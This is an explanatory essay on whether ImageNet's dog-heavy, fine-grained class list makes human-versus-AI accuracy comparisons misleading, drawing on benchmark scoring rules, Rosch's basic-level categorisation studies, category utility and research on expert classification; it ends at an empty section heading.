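# Whether task categories built for machines make human-AI comparisons misleading

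## What is compared, and the argument that the comparison misleads

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition programs and occasionally to compare them with people. If a photograph's label is "Eskimo dog", a person who answers "dog" is marked wrong. "Siberian husky" would also be wrong, because it is a separate category. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the program GoogLeNet, shows a husky and an Eskimo dog side by side as an example of categories that may take an expert to tell apart.

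Before people and machines can be compared, somebody has to divide the field into kinds of object for an image program, or into questions or jobs for a language model. The worry is that this division can settle who comes out ahead, especially if it is full of distinctions that people seldom draw, such as those between breeds. These distinctions are appropriate in a test of breed recognition, but they become a problem when they count towards an overall score that is used to support a claim like "computers now recognise images better than people do".

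### How a benchmark scores an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key and a rule for scoring answers. On ImageNet, the items are photographs, and each possible answer is a class, one of 1,000 fixed labels. The labels come from a taxonomy, a set of categories ordered by inclusion, in which animals include dogs and dogs include beagles. People usually name things at the middle level, which psychologists call the basic level ("dog", "chair"). The superordinate level ("animal", "furniture") is above it, and the subordinate level ("beagle", "kitchen chair") is below it. Granularity is how finely a list divides its field.

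A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test, under stated conditions. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks whose makers explain how they measured human performance, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their field if the report calls them experts, and the resources they could use. On ImageNet, a passer-by, a researcher who has practised on the class list for weeks and a dog-show judge would give three different baselines. In the human tests, people pick from that list, which has no plain "dog" option, so someone who can't tell the breed has to guess one.

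Three scoring rules are common. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the first answer matches the single label in the key. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of five answers matches that label. Multi-label accuracy is the share for which the answer matches any label that reviewers have judged correct for the image.

Top-5 came first as a repair. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' account of the yearly contest built on ImageNet, explain that they could not afford to label every object in more than a million pictures, so each picture got one label. A photograph with a strawberry and an apple might have only "strawberry" in the key, and a program could not know which fruit to name. Five guesses take care of that. Over N images the error is

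(1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the label in the key for image i, cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the five answers, and d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Because of the minimum, one hit among the five is enough.

Top-5 accuracy is sometimes too generous. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out that the list has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognizes a turtle can name all five and be certain to be marked correct. They prefer multi-label accuracy, which across 72 models was a median of 8.9 percentage points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5.

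The share of pictures found to need more than one label depends on how thoroughly reviewers look. Shankar and colleagues reviewed only labels that some model had proposed, and found that 18.2% of the validation images, the 50,000 pictures on which researchers usually test, needed more than one. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) puts the share at roughly 40% in 625 classes, where trained annotators had to label every object on the list, and finds that about another 5% have no correct label. Top-1 accuracy is still the most widely reported figure in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026).

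Multi-label accuracy does little for the person who said "dog", though. It helps when a picture contains both a desk and a laptop, or when two labels mean the same thing. A picture of an Eskimo dog still has only one right label, and "husky" counts as a mistake. Allowing five guesses helps somewhat more, but five guesses can't cover the 24 terriers on the list.

The organisers once used a measure, hierarchical error, that accounted for granularity directly. The penalty for a mistake was the height in the taxonomy of the lowest category containing both the answer and the label, so the penalty was small for confusing two dog breeds and large for calling a dog a container ship. They dropped the measure in 2012 because it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error did. That is a good reason in a contest among programs, but the measures might rank a program and a person differently,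 because their mistakes may fall in very different parts of the taxonomy.

### Where the thousand classes came from

The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and arranges the nouns in a hierarchy. The ImageNet project aimed to collect pictures for those nouns. The collection had over 3 million pictures in more than 5,000 categories when it was introduced in 2009, and over 14 million for 21,841 synsets by August 2014. The yearly contest, which started in 2010, needed a smaller fixed list.

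Russakovsky and colleagues describe how they made the list of 1,000 classes. In the first year they drew synsets at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, partly because the contest now asked programs to draw a box around the object, which can't be done sensibly for a class like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, "to allow for evaluation of more fine-grained object classification". That year's contest also had a side event on dogs alone, which ImageNet (2012) announced in May as a task with "120 dog sub-classes". The list has stayed the same since 2012.

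Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 dog breeds, and Shankar and colleagues count 118. The workshop slides by Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, help to explain the difference, because their "dogs" include two wild species, the dhole and the African hunting dog.

The list has "beagle" but no "dog" because the organisers required that no class be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. The rule requires a choice of level in each branch, but the level can differ between branches. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, notes that most foods are at the basic level, such as "pizza", "bagel" and "potpie", with no "pepperoni pizza" or "sesame seed bagel". Deng and colleagues count 130 classes of canines, 59 of birds and 27 of food.

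Some of the classes for things other than animals are narrow too. The list has no "car" or "guitar", and instead of "chair" it has barber chair, folding chair, rocking chair and others. Bananas and lemons appear under their everyday names, but the only apple is a Granny Smith. Still, no other group is divided as finely as the dogs. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ask whether a list with more than a tenth of its classes given to dog breeds reflects human experience or the outlook of dog owners. Wild animals take up another large block. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, count 269 such classes and add that the list's makers consulted no wildlife experts.

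The organisers used broader categories for another task, the object-detection contest of 2013. They wanted 200 classes that people would find easy to identify and label, so they merged the fine-grained ones into "mostly basic-level object categories". All the bird species became "bird", and "dog" became a class. About 77% of the validation and test pictures for this task came from the older contest, so the correct label for the same photograph could be "Eskimo dog" in one contest and "dog" in the other.

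Each picture's label in the answer key began as the search term that had found it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a grid of pictures with one proposed class and ticked those that contained it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that these workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. Few of them could have told 24 kinds of terrier apart, so a picture found under the wrong search term had a good chance of keeping the wrong label.

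According to Shankar and colleagues, the dog labels seem to be fairly accurate because many come from captions that the dogs' owners wrote. Labels in other fine-grained classes are often wrong. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check the weasel family, and the label was right for 68% of the minks, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and 2% of the black-footed ferrets. A zoologist who identified every animal correctly would therefore be marked wrong on almost all of that last class. Some classes hardly differ. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, as are "laptop" and "notebook". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes such pairs as "distinctions between essentially identical groups of images".

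### The argument

The case against the comparison has four premises.

1. People name and sort things mostly at one middle level of a taxonomy, the basic level.
2. Below that level, people lose more accuracy than models do.
3. An overall score averages over categories, so dividing a domain more finely gives that domain more weight.
4. Readers take the score as a verdict on a broad ability, such as recognising what is in a picture, in which those fine distinctions count for little.

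If all four hold, the comparison misleads in the model's favour.

The claim about the basic level rests on experiments that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues published in 1976. A preference for basic-level names doesn't show that people are inaccurate below that level, since someone can prefer to say "dog" and still know that the dog is a beagle. The argument therefore needs the separate claim about accuracy, which has support on ImageNet. Both Russakovsky and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues found that closely related animals, especially dogs, gave their human participants more trouble than they gave the programs. It is a much bigger claim that the same holds for fine distinctions in general. If there are fields where models lose more accuracy than people below the basic level, fine categories there would make people look better by comparison.

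The averaging premise follows from arithmetic. ImageNet uses class-balanced sampling, so every class has the same number of test pictures, 100. With 118 breeds, dogs make up 11.8% of the test. If the breeds were merged into one class, "dog", and the other 882 classes were kept, dogs would make up about 0.1%, even though the animals and the skill of everyone who takes the test would be the same.

It is harder to establish how readers interpret a score, but some examples are easy to find. A Fudan University commentary on the AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, says AI in 2023 outperformed humans "on basic tasks such as image classification", although telling breeds of terrier apart is hardly basic. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the chapter of the 2026 Index on what AI systems can do, has a headline about AI "surpassing human-level performance", though it covers far more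 than images. People who build and study these tests tend to be more careful. Tsipras and colleagues call benchmarks "only proxies for real-world tasks that we actually care about", and Shankar and colleagues warn against an "overly broad interpretation" of ImageNet results.

Here, a comparison misleads if it invites a wrong inference, even when the score is correct and nobody cheated. The inference is from "this program gave more right answers on these items" to "this program is better at recognising things". It depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Even when the model is ahead, the comparison can exaggerate its lead. If a model is slightly better than people at everyday recognition, a long list of breeds in the test can make it look far better.

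### The case for counting the fine distinctions

One could reply that telling a husky from an Eskimo dog is a real skill. A model that has it can do something useful that most people can't, and a test that leaves it out misses this difference between the model and most people.

ImageNet's organisers had good reason to want that skill. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the contest's goal as estimating what photographs contain "for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation". A person searching a photo archive for a Saluki has no use for ten thousand pictures labelled "dog". The organisers included dog breeds to test whether programs could separate classes that look very much alike, and the comparison with people came later, to put the programs' scores in perspective. Mueller points out that "pliers" is specific enough for most conversations, but if a master electrician asks for pliers,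 an apprentice may sensibly ask which ones. The right level of category depends on the job, and some jobs need categories much narrower than the basic level.

An alternative list with one class for all dogs would also have weights, because it would give no weight to differences between breeds. A breeder or a vet would disagree with that choice.

All of this seems right, and it weakens the fourth premise in particular. If a reader wants to know which system to trust with labelling an archive by breed, the fine distinctions matter a lot, and a score that includes them isn't misleading. But the reply justifies only having breeds in the test, not having 118 of them against 27 classes of food. Those proportions came from a random draw from WordNet, some removal by hand and a decision to make room for a dog contest. The organisers never described measuring what people search for or what they need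 to recognise in a day.

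## The basic level, where people first name and sort things

The first premise of the argument, that people mostly name and sort things at one middle level, goes back to *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which reports twelve experiments on everyday objects. Rosch and colleagues argued that certain attributes tend to occur together in the world, and that categories tend to follow these groupings. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are, and a thing that looks like a chair is more likely to be good for sitting on than a thing that looks like a cat. Psychologists and anthropologists had tended to assume instead that the world is a continuum which each language divides in its own way.

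That still leaves open how wide a category should be. Narrow categories carry more information, since someone who knows that a thing is a living-room chair knows a little more about it than someone who knows only that it is a chair. But there are many narrow categories, and most of the differences between them don't matter for what a person is doing. Rosch and colleagues proposed that people settle on the basic level, which is the most inclusive level at which the members of a category still share many attributes. Items of furniture share almost no attributes, chairs share many, and kitchen chairs share hardly more than chairs in general.

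### Attributes, movements and shapes

To test this, Rosch and colleagues chose nine taxonomies, each with three levels that ordinary English speakers agree on, containing 90 names in all. Two hundred psychology students each received nine names from a single level and had about a minute and a half per name to list every attribute they could think of. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists, making only the changes they all agreed on. The corrected attribute counts were as follows, with averages for the two lower levels.

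| Taxonomy | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, e.g. chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Musical instrument, e.g. guitar, folk guitar | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Clothing, e.g. pants, Levis | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Fruit, e.g. apple, Mackintosh apple | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Tool, e.g. hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle, e.g. car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
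| Tree, e.g. maple, silver maple | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish, e.g. trout, rainbow trout | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird, e.g. sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

In the first five rows, the number of attributes rises sharply from the top level to the middle one and then barely changes. The judges left no attributes under "furniture". A chair has legs, a seat and a back and holds people, and "kitchen chair" added nothing to that list. Vehicles fit this pattern less well, because the narrower kinds added about five attributes each. The three rows for living things are quite different, for reasons explained below.

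The study checked whether these lists only reflected what people remember about words by having two paid subjects look at twenty real or pictured examples of each of nine categories, in shops, streets, bird books and an aquarium, and list what they saw. Their lists included every attribute on the corrected lists, plus about one new attribute per category.

Another 200 students described, step by step, the movements they make when they use each object. Furniture as a whole had one movement that enough students mentioned to be counted, while chairs, tables and lamps averaged 11.7 and the narrower kinds averaged 12.3. People sit down on a kitchen chair much as they do on any other chair.

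The shape experiments are useful because they don't depend on words. Rosch and colleagues gathered at least 100 pictures for each of 16 categories such as cats, cars and tables, picked four suitable ones per category at random, traced their outlines and measured how far pairs of outlines overlapped. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, members of the same basic category (two cars) overlapped more than members of the same superordinate category (a car and a motorcycle). Members of the same subordinate category (two sports cars) overlapped somewhat more still in five of six cases, but the gain was always smaller than the gain from the superordinate to the basic level. The researchers also drew averages of two outlines and asked students to identify them. Students named 25 of the 32 basic-level averages correctly. When an average combined two different kinds of furniture or vehicle, they did no better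 than chance at picking even the broad category, unless one of the original objects was still recognisable.

### What people call things, and how children sort them

The naming experiment bears most directly on a benchmark because it comes closest to asking someone what is in a photograph. Rosch and colleagues used 54 colour pictures, two for each of the 27 middle-level names, and ninety students wrote the name of the object under each picture they saw. Some students had nine pictures, one from each taxonomy, so "furniture" was enough to single out the chair. Others had 27 pictures and needed "chair". Ten students had all 54, including a kitchen chair and a living-room chair, which only a subordinate name could tell apart. All the students looked through their whole packet before they started naming.

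The packet made almost no difference to the names students gave. Of the 1,618 names they wrote, 1,595 (98.6%) were at the basic level, counting "tree", "fish" and "bird" as basic for the living things. Fourteen were subordinate and one was superordinate. Among the ten students who saw everything, 530 of 540 answers were basic-level names, even though "chair" then fitted two pictures. In nine of the fifteen cases that the researchers could check, students avoided the superordinate word even though it was more frequent in written English than the basic one, so they weren't simply choosing the most common word.

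One limit of the design is that participants were told to write down what the object was, but no partner had to find the right picture from their answer. The experiment therefore shows what people say by default, not whether they would still say "chair" to a furniture remover with two chairs in front of him.

Rosch and colleagues tested forty more students to check whether the earlier ones had written "chair" because they knew no other name. Half judged whether superordinate names fitted the pictures and made no mistakes. The other half saw two pictures side by side with one subordinate name and ticked the picture it described. They made no errors on 16 of the 18 pairs of manufactured objects and fruit. For living things, with names like "oak" and "trout", they told the three birds apart but confused oaks with maples and made errors on all the fish.

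This small check casts doubt on the step from the argument's first premise to its second, that people lose accuracy below the basic level. People used the basic-level names for chairs, hammers and trousers, but were nearly perfect one level down. The preference for basic-level names went together with ignorance of the finer categories only for fish and trees. However, choosing between two pictures is far easier than choosing among 1,000 labels, so the good scores on chairs and hammers are weak evidence of how people would do on a long list of chairs. People's accuracy on fine categories seems to depend a lot on the subject, and animals, which make up much of ImageNet, may be one of the harder ones.

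Young children show the same preference more strongly. When 30 three-year-olds each named nine of the pictures, 269 of their 270 answers were basic-level names, though some were wrong (grapes were often called "blueberries"). American Sign Language has fewer fixed signs for objects than English has words. Rosch and colleagues found that it had regular signs for 90% of the basic-level names of manufactured objects and fruit, 33% of the superordinate names and 8% of the subordinate ones.

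The sorting experiments tested whether this reflects more than vocabulary. A child saw three pictures and had to put together the two that were "the same kind of thing". In one version, two of the pictures came from the same basic category (two cats and a car). In the other, the matching pair shared only a superordinate category (a cat and a dog, with a car). Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time in the first version and 55% in the second, where guessing would give 33%. Four-year-olds scored 100% and 96%. The three-year-olds could name only 65% of the basic-level pairs they sorted, so knowing the words can't be the whole explanation.

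The researchers showed older children sixteen pictures and asked them to sort the pictures into groups. In kindergarten and first grade, 14 of 16 children made the expected groups when the groups were shoes, chairs, cars and faces of one type, but only 8 of 16 did when the groups were clothing, furniture, vehicles and people.

The score of 99% is a little less impressive than it looks, because the odd picture always came from the other superordinate category. A child who paired two cats had to reject a car, never a dog. The result shows that children see that two cats belong together before they reliably see that a cat and a dog do, but it doesn't show that they can tell cats from dogs. Rosch and colleagues did not test sorting below the basic level, because the children were already close to perfect at the basic level and a comparison would have needed a new experiment.

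### Trees, fish and birds

The basic level for these students was "tree", "fish" and "bird", not "oak", "trout" and "sparrow" as Rosch and colleagues had expected. That expectation came from anthropologists, above all Brent Berlin, who had argued that plant names in the world's languages first develop around the level of the genus, such as oak or maple. In the table above, "tree" already has 10 attributes, and "maple" or "birch" adds only one more on average. The results for movements and names showed the same pattern.

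The researchers considered two explanations. The first was that oaks and maples might not form separate bundles, since across all varieties the two overlap in the shape of the tree, the leaf and the seed. Berlin replied that people in any one place meet only a few varieties, and that these are distinct enough. Rosch and colleagues came to think that living things probably allow two basic levels, and that their city-dwelling students did not know enough to use the lower one. The next section discusses this question of expertise.

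Mammals are an exception. English speakers call a dog a dog and hardly ever a mammal, so the basic level for mammals is one step lower than for birds and fish. Rosch and colleagues attributed this to people knowing more about mammals. They also expected atypical members of a category to have a level of their own, so people would recognise a penguin or a flamingo as such before recognising it as a bird.

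More of ImageNet's list therefore lies below the basic level than the dogs alone would suggest. A class for a typical songbird is as subordinate for these students as "beagle" is, because they would call the songbird a "bird". Counting the classes that are too fine requires deciding whose basic level to use, and looking for categories with unusually many subdivisions is not enough.

### Measuring how useful a category is

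Rosch and colleagues also tried to define the basic level with a formula. The cue validity of an attribute for a category is the probability, P(c|f), that a thing with the attribute belongs to the category. Wings are a good cue for "bird" because most things with wings are birds. The cue validity of a category is the sum of the cue validities of its attributes, and this sum should be highest at the basic level. "Furniture" should score low because its members share few attributes, and "kitchen chair" should score low because its attributes also belong to other chairs.

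If these are ordinary probabilities, the widest category always scores highest. Every winged bird is also a winged animal, so wings can't be a better cue for "bird" than for "animal". The psychologist Gregory Murphy made this objection in 1982, and *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) starts from it. Rosch and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They said in a footnote that their measure was not a true probability and ignored how common each category is, but they did not give an exact formula that avoids the problem.

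The reverse probability, P(f|c), is the probability that a member of the category has the feature. It doesn't identify the basic level either, because it tends to favour the narrowest category. For example, a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general, since some birds can't.

Corter and Gluck's solution was to ask what a category is good for. Their answer is that it helps people to guess the features of a thing they know little about. Suppose that a feature occurs in a share P(f) of all things, and that someone guesses "it has this feature" equally often. Experiments on guessing suggest that people do roughly this. The guess and the feature then coincide with probability P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². If the guesser learns that the thing belongs to category c, the figure becomes P(f|c)². The gain is the difference between the two, and it arises only as often as members of c turn up, so it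 has to be multiplied by P(c). Adding up over the features gives the category utility:

CU(c) = P(c) × Σ_f [P(f|c)² − P(f)²].

For example, a set of eight animals might contain two beagles, two poodles, two robins and two crows. All the dogs bark and have four legs, and all the birds have feathers and wings. Each kind also has one feature of its own: a three-coloured coat for the beagles, a woolly coat for the poodles, a red breast for the robins and black plumage for the crows. Four of these eight features occur in half of the animals and the other four in a quarter, so the sum of P(f)² is 4 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/16 = 1.25. This measures how well someone can guess an animal's features without knowing its category.

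- **Animal.** All eight are animals, so the word adds no information. CU = 1 × (1.25 − 1.25) = 0.
- **Dog.** Barking and four legs are now certain, and each of the two coats has a probability of one half. The sum of P(f|c)² is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, and half of the animals are dogs. CU = 1/2 × (2.5 − 1.25) = 0.625.
- **Beagle.** Three features are certain and the other five are impossible, so the sum is 3, but only a quarter of the animals are beagles. CU = 1/4 × (3 − 1.25) = 0.4375.

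The middle level, "dog", scores highest. The guesser learns more about any one animal from "beagle" than from "dog" (1.75 against 1.25), but "beagle" applies half as often. By contrast, cue validity for the same eight animals totals 8 for "animal", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "beagle", so it ranks the least informative word first.

The formula scores one category at a time, which matters when comparing whole lists. Someone who learned all four narrow categories would gain 4 × 0.4375 = 1.75 in total, while someone who learned only "dog" and "bird" would gain 1.25. The finer list predicts more, but it needs twice as many categories, and each one takes a person some effort to learn and remember. This is much less of a drawback for a program that can easily store a thousand classes, which may be one reason why the level that suits people differs from the level that suits a benchmark.

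The result also depends on the features and on the set of animals. If each kind had four features of its own, "dog" and "beagle" would tie, and with five or more, "beagle" would score higher. If the set contained only the four dogs, "dog" would drop to 0 and "beagle" would score 0.25. Rosch and colleagues similarly wrote that if the only things under consideration were very short Phillips screwdrivers, then screwdrivers of slightly different lengths could count as basic categories. They thought this might describe "the classification system of a specialized machine" but not how human experts think.

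Corter and Gluck report that category utility picks out the basic level for both everyday objects and artificial categories. Everyday basic-level words are also short and common, and children learn them early, so it is hard to tell which of these properties makes the level special. Experimenters can control for these properties by using invented categories. When they arranged the features so that the middle level should be basic, people learned or named that level fastest. The arrangement of features is therefore enough to produce the effect, although familiar words may well strengthen it.

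### Which level people recognise first

Rosch and colleagues also claimed that people see a chair as a chair first and only then work out that it is furniture or a kitchen chair. They tested this with 45 students, who heard a name, saw a picture half a second later and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. When they did match, the students took an average of 535 milliseconds with basic-level names, 591 with superordinate names and 659 with subordinate names. The error rate was about 2% at every level, so subordinate names slowed the students down without making them noticeably less accurate. The pictures showed only manufactured objects and fruit.

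This was the standard view for about twenty-five years. Then a group in Toulouse began testing people with briefly flashed photographs of natural scenes. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, showed people pictures for 26 milliseconds and asked them to lift a finger from a button as fast as possible if they saw an animal. In other rounds the same people responded only to birds or, in a second experiment, only to dogs. They took 40 milliseconds longer to respond to birds than to animals, and 65 milliseconds longer to respond to dogs. They were also slightly less accurate, catching 94.7% of the dogs when looking for dogs and 96.8% of the same pictures when looking for animals. This could hardly happen if people had to recognise a dog before they could infer that it was an animal.

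Macé and colleagues think that the visual system gets a coarse impression first and refines it. They explain the older results by the time it takes to match a picture to a name. "Dog" comes to mind faster than "animal", and by the time people have found the word, the finer impression is ready too. Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, support the idea of a coarse first impression. They flashed pictures of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars for 12.5 milliseconds, some filtered to leave only blurred shapes or only fine detail. People could tell animals from cars by blurred shapes alone, but they needed the detail to tell birds from other animals or ducks from pigeons. Two computer models showed much the same pattern of accuracy, which suggests that the pattern comes from the pictures and not from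 something peculiar to the brain.

The delay in the Toulouse result depends a lot on what people must tell the dog apart from, as Macé and colleagues themselves found. When people looked for dogs, half of the non-dog pictures showed other animals, and these caused 95% of the false alarms. In a follow-up experiment with 14 people, the researchers varied this share. With no other animals among the pictures, people responded to dogs in 391 milliseconds, about as fast as they responded to animals in general (395). Their response time rose to 459 milliseconds when half of the non-dog pictures showed other animals and to 478 when all of them did, while accuracy fell from 96.4% to 90.1%.

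In the 1976 experiment, the wrong names always came from a different superordinate category, so a student might have to reject "apple" for a picture of a chair but never "table". This resembles the easiest of the three conditions in Toulouse, where the two levels tied. The teams' choice of wrong answers may therefore explain part of their disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because Rosch and colleagues measured a 56-millisecond lead for the basic level, not a tie, and *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* reports a clear superordinate advantage even with categories controlled for similarity.

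Palmeri and Mack (2015), in *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, point out another difference: people in the flash experiments look for the same thing hundreds of times in a row, while in the older experiments the question changes from picture to picture, for example from "animal" to "bird". Mack and Palmeri tested the effects of brief display and repeated questions separately. The basic level lost its lead only when the pictures were shown briefly and the question stayed the same. When the question changed each time, "bird" came first even with brief pictures, but if the same level happened to come up several times in a row, the advantage began to move towards the superordinate level. This reply is persuasive, since people outside a laboratory rarely look for animals several hundred times in a row.

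Ashtiani and colleagues cite work by Poncet and Fabre-Thorpe in which the superordinate advantage held at exposures from 25 to 500 milliseconds, so it may not depend on brief exposure. However, *Object Categorization Processing Differs According to Category Level* reports that people were again faster at the basic level in a task with names and line drawings, though they were more accurate at that level only for animals and plants, and did better at the superordinate level for furniture. Brown University (2015) describes an experiment in which people classed pictures faster and more accurately when a computer model could distinguish them more easily. The researchers then asked whether category level matters at all after accounting for that effect.

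This dispute matters less for human-AI comparisons than its size suggests. Rosch wrote in a later chapter, *Principles of Categorization*, that her principles were about the categories found in a culture and were not a model of how the mind processes them. People with time to look at a photograph will get past "animal" anyway, and the naming experiment, which tested what they then call the thing, found nearly unanimous answers. The two camps also disagree only about whether "animal" or "dog" comes first. In the 1976 experiment and in the flash experiments that included a third level, ordinary people were slowest or least accurate with names as narrow as "duck" or "kitchen chair".

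## How expertise, culture and purpose change the basic level

One participant in the 1976 experiments was an aeroplane mechanic, whose answers about aeroplanes were unlike everyone else's. Rosch and colleagues took this as a sign that knowledge can change how people classify things, and they wondered whether a fish specialist would treat trout and salmon as basic categories. If knowledge does have this effect, whether a benchmark's categories are too fine depends on the person. A list of bird species may be too fine for most city-dwellers but suit a birdwatcher.

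### Dog experts and birdwatchers

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this idea in three experiments, each with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts. They recruited the experts, who all had at least ten years' experience, through local clubs. Nobody was an expert on both animals, so the researchers could compare each person's answers inside and outside their own field. Any difference would have to come from knowledge of the animal, not from something like a larger vocabulary.

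In the first experiment, dog experts and bird experts had two minutes per name to list the characteristics of animals, dogs, birds, four breeds of dog and four common birds. A characteristic counted as new if the person had not already listed it for a wider category, so "has wings" counted for "bird" but not again for "robin". Across behaviour, body parts, colour and size, the bird experts listed an average of 8.0 new characteristics for "bird" and 8.0 for each kind of bird, while the dog experts listed 8.2 and 5.9. The dog experts listed 7.7 for "dog" and 7.8 for each breed, while the bird experts listed 8.8 and 5.6. Experts listed no more than the other group about their own animal in general, but they listed more about what sets one breed or species apart from another.

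In the second experiment, people saw 86 pictures, roughly one every two seconds, and named each as quickly as they could. Eight of the pictures showed common birds and common breeds of dog. Bird experts gave the narrow name, such as "robin", on 74% of trials with birds. Dog experts named the breed on only 40% of trials with dogs and still said "dog" on 60%. Outside their own field, the two groups together used basic-level names on 76% of trials.

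Tanaka and Taylor attribute the difference between the groups to what the experts do with their animals. Birdwatching largely consists of identifying species quickly and correctly. Dog experts train, groom and breed dogs, usually of one or two breeds, and seldom need to identify a dog's breed. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with any of the breeds in the pictures. Tanaka and Taylor proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and they used only four pictures per animal, but it seems plausible. It also means that the level a person uses depends on the purpose of their experience as well as its length.

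After the naming task, the researchers asked people to give the narrow names for the four pictures from the field they did not know. Failures affected only 3% of trials, so most people who had said "bird" knew it was a robin, just as the students in 1976 could pick out a kitchen chair they had called a "chair". But the animals were very familiar. All the dogs were among the twenty breeds Americans registered most often, so the result is little evidence of how well people would name an Eskimo dog.

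The third experiment measured how quickly people could confirm that a name fitted a picture. The average times, in milliseconds, were:

| Who judged which animal | Breed or species | "Dog" or "bird" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

Outside their field, people were 87 to 93 milliseconds slower with the narrow name than with the basic one. Inside it, the difference almost disappeared. People also wrongly rejected correct narrow names 10% of the time outside their field and 2% of the time inside it. With "dog" and "bird", the error rates were 4% and 3%. The 1976 experiment, which left out animals, found no such rise in errors. Tanaka and Taylor's results therefore give some direct support to the argument's claim that people lose accuracy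 below the basic level, at least for non-experts identifying animals. The loss might have been larger in a harder test, because they showed everyone the list of 16 animals beforehand and used wrong names that belonged to animals that looked different.

Researchers can describe these results as the basic level moving down as people learn more. Tanaka and Taylor preferred to say that it stays where it is while the level below becomes easier to reach, because even for a dog judge, "dog" is still the widest category whose members have roughly the same shape. In *The Expertise of Perception*, Tanaka and Philibert (2022) keep both ideas by separating a "structural" basic level, which depends on how things look, from a "psychological" one, which depends on the observer's experience and intentions. A comparison between people and machines concerns the psychological level, because it tests what people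 can recognise and name.

Changing the basic level doesn't always take decades. Tanaka and Philibert describe an experiment by Gauthier and Tarr with invented creatures called Greebles, which come in families and differ in small details of their parts. After ten training sessions over two weeks, people identified individual Greebles about as quickly as they identified the families. The skill carried over to new Greebles with similar parts, but not to new families. A boy called Ari became fascinated by birds at two and could identify 118 kinds of perching bird before he was five.

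### Why knowledge makes "beagle" more useful

Category utility, which measures how much a category helps people guess a thing's features, helps explain why experts prefer narrower names. The earlier example had two beagles, two poodles, two robins and two crows. All the dogs shared two features, all the birds shared two others, and each of the four kinds had one feature of its own. An expert knows more of these distinguishing features, so suppose each kind has n of them instead of one.

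Someone who knows nothing about an animal's category starts from a sum of 1 + n/4. The four shared features each occur in half of the animals and contribute 4 × 1/4, and the 4n peculiar features each occur in a quarter of them and contribute 4n × 1/16. If the animal is a dog, two features are certain and 2n features, those of beagles and poodles, have a probability of one half, which gives 2 + n/2. If it is a beagle, 2 + n features are certain. Subtracting the starting sum and multiplying by how common each category is gives

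CU(dog) = 1/2 × (1 + n/4) = 0.5 + 0.125n

CU(beagle) = 1/4 × (1 + 3n/4) = 0.25 + 0.1875n.

"Dog" starts ahead, but each additional feature helps "beagle" more. Both score 1 at n = 4, and "beagle" is ahead when n is greater than 4.

Facts about beagles are useful only to someone who can tell that a dog is a beagle. When people don't always find out that a thing belongs to a category, Corter and Gluck set the first factor in the formula to the probability that they do. If beagles have eight features that other dogs lack, "beagle" scores 1.75 and "dog" scores 1.5. For a person who recognises only half of the beagles, the score for "beagle" falls to 0.875, and "dog" is the better category to rely on. Experts know more about each breed and recognise more of its members, both of which raise the breed's score.

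The formula explains the direction of the change better than its size. If there were k equally common breeds of dog and k kinds of bird, instead of two of each, "beagle" and "dog" would tie at n = 2k. With 100 breeds, a person would have to know more than 200 features peculiar to beagles before "beagle" beat "dog", and nobody knows that many. Yet birdwatchers, who can choose from hundreds of species, say "robin". A likely reason is that the formula scores one category at a time, while an expert who has already learned a hundred names can use all of them.

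### Penguins and faces

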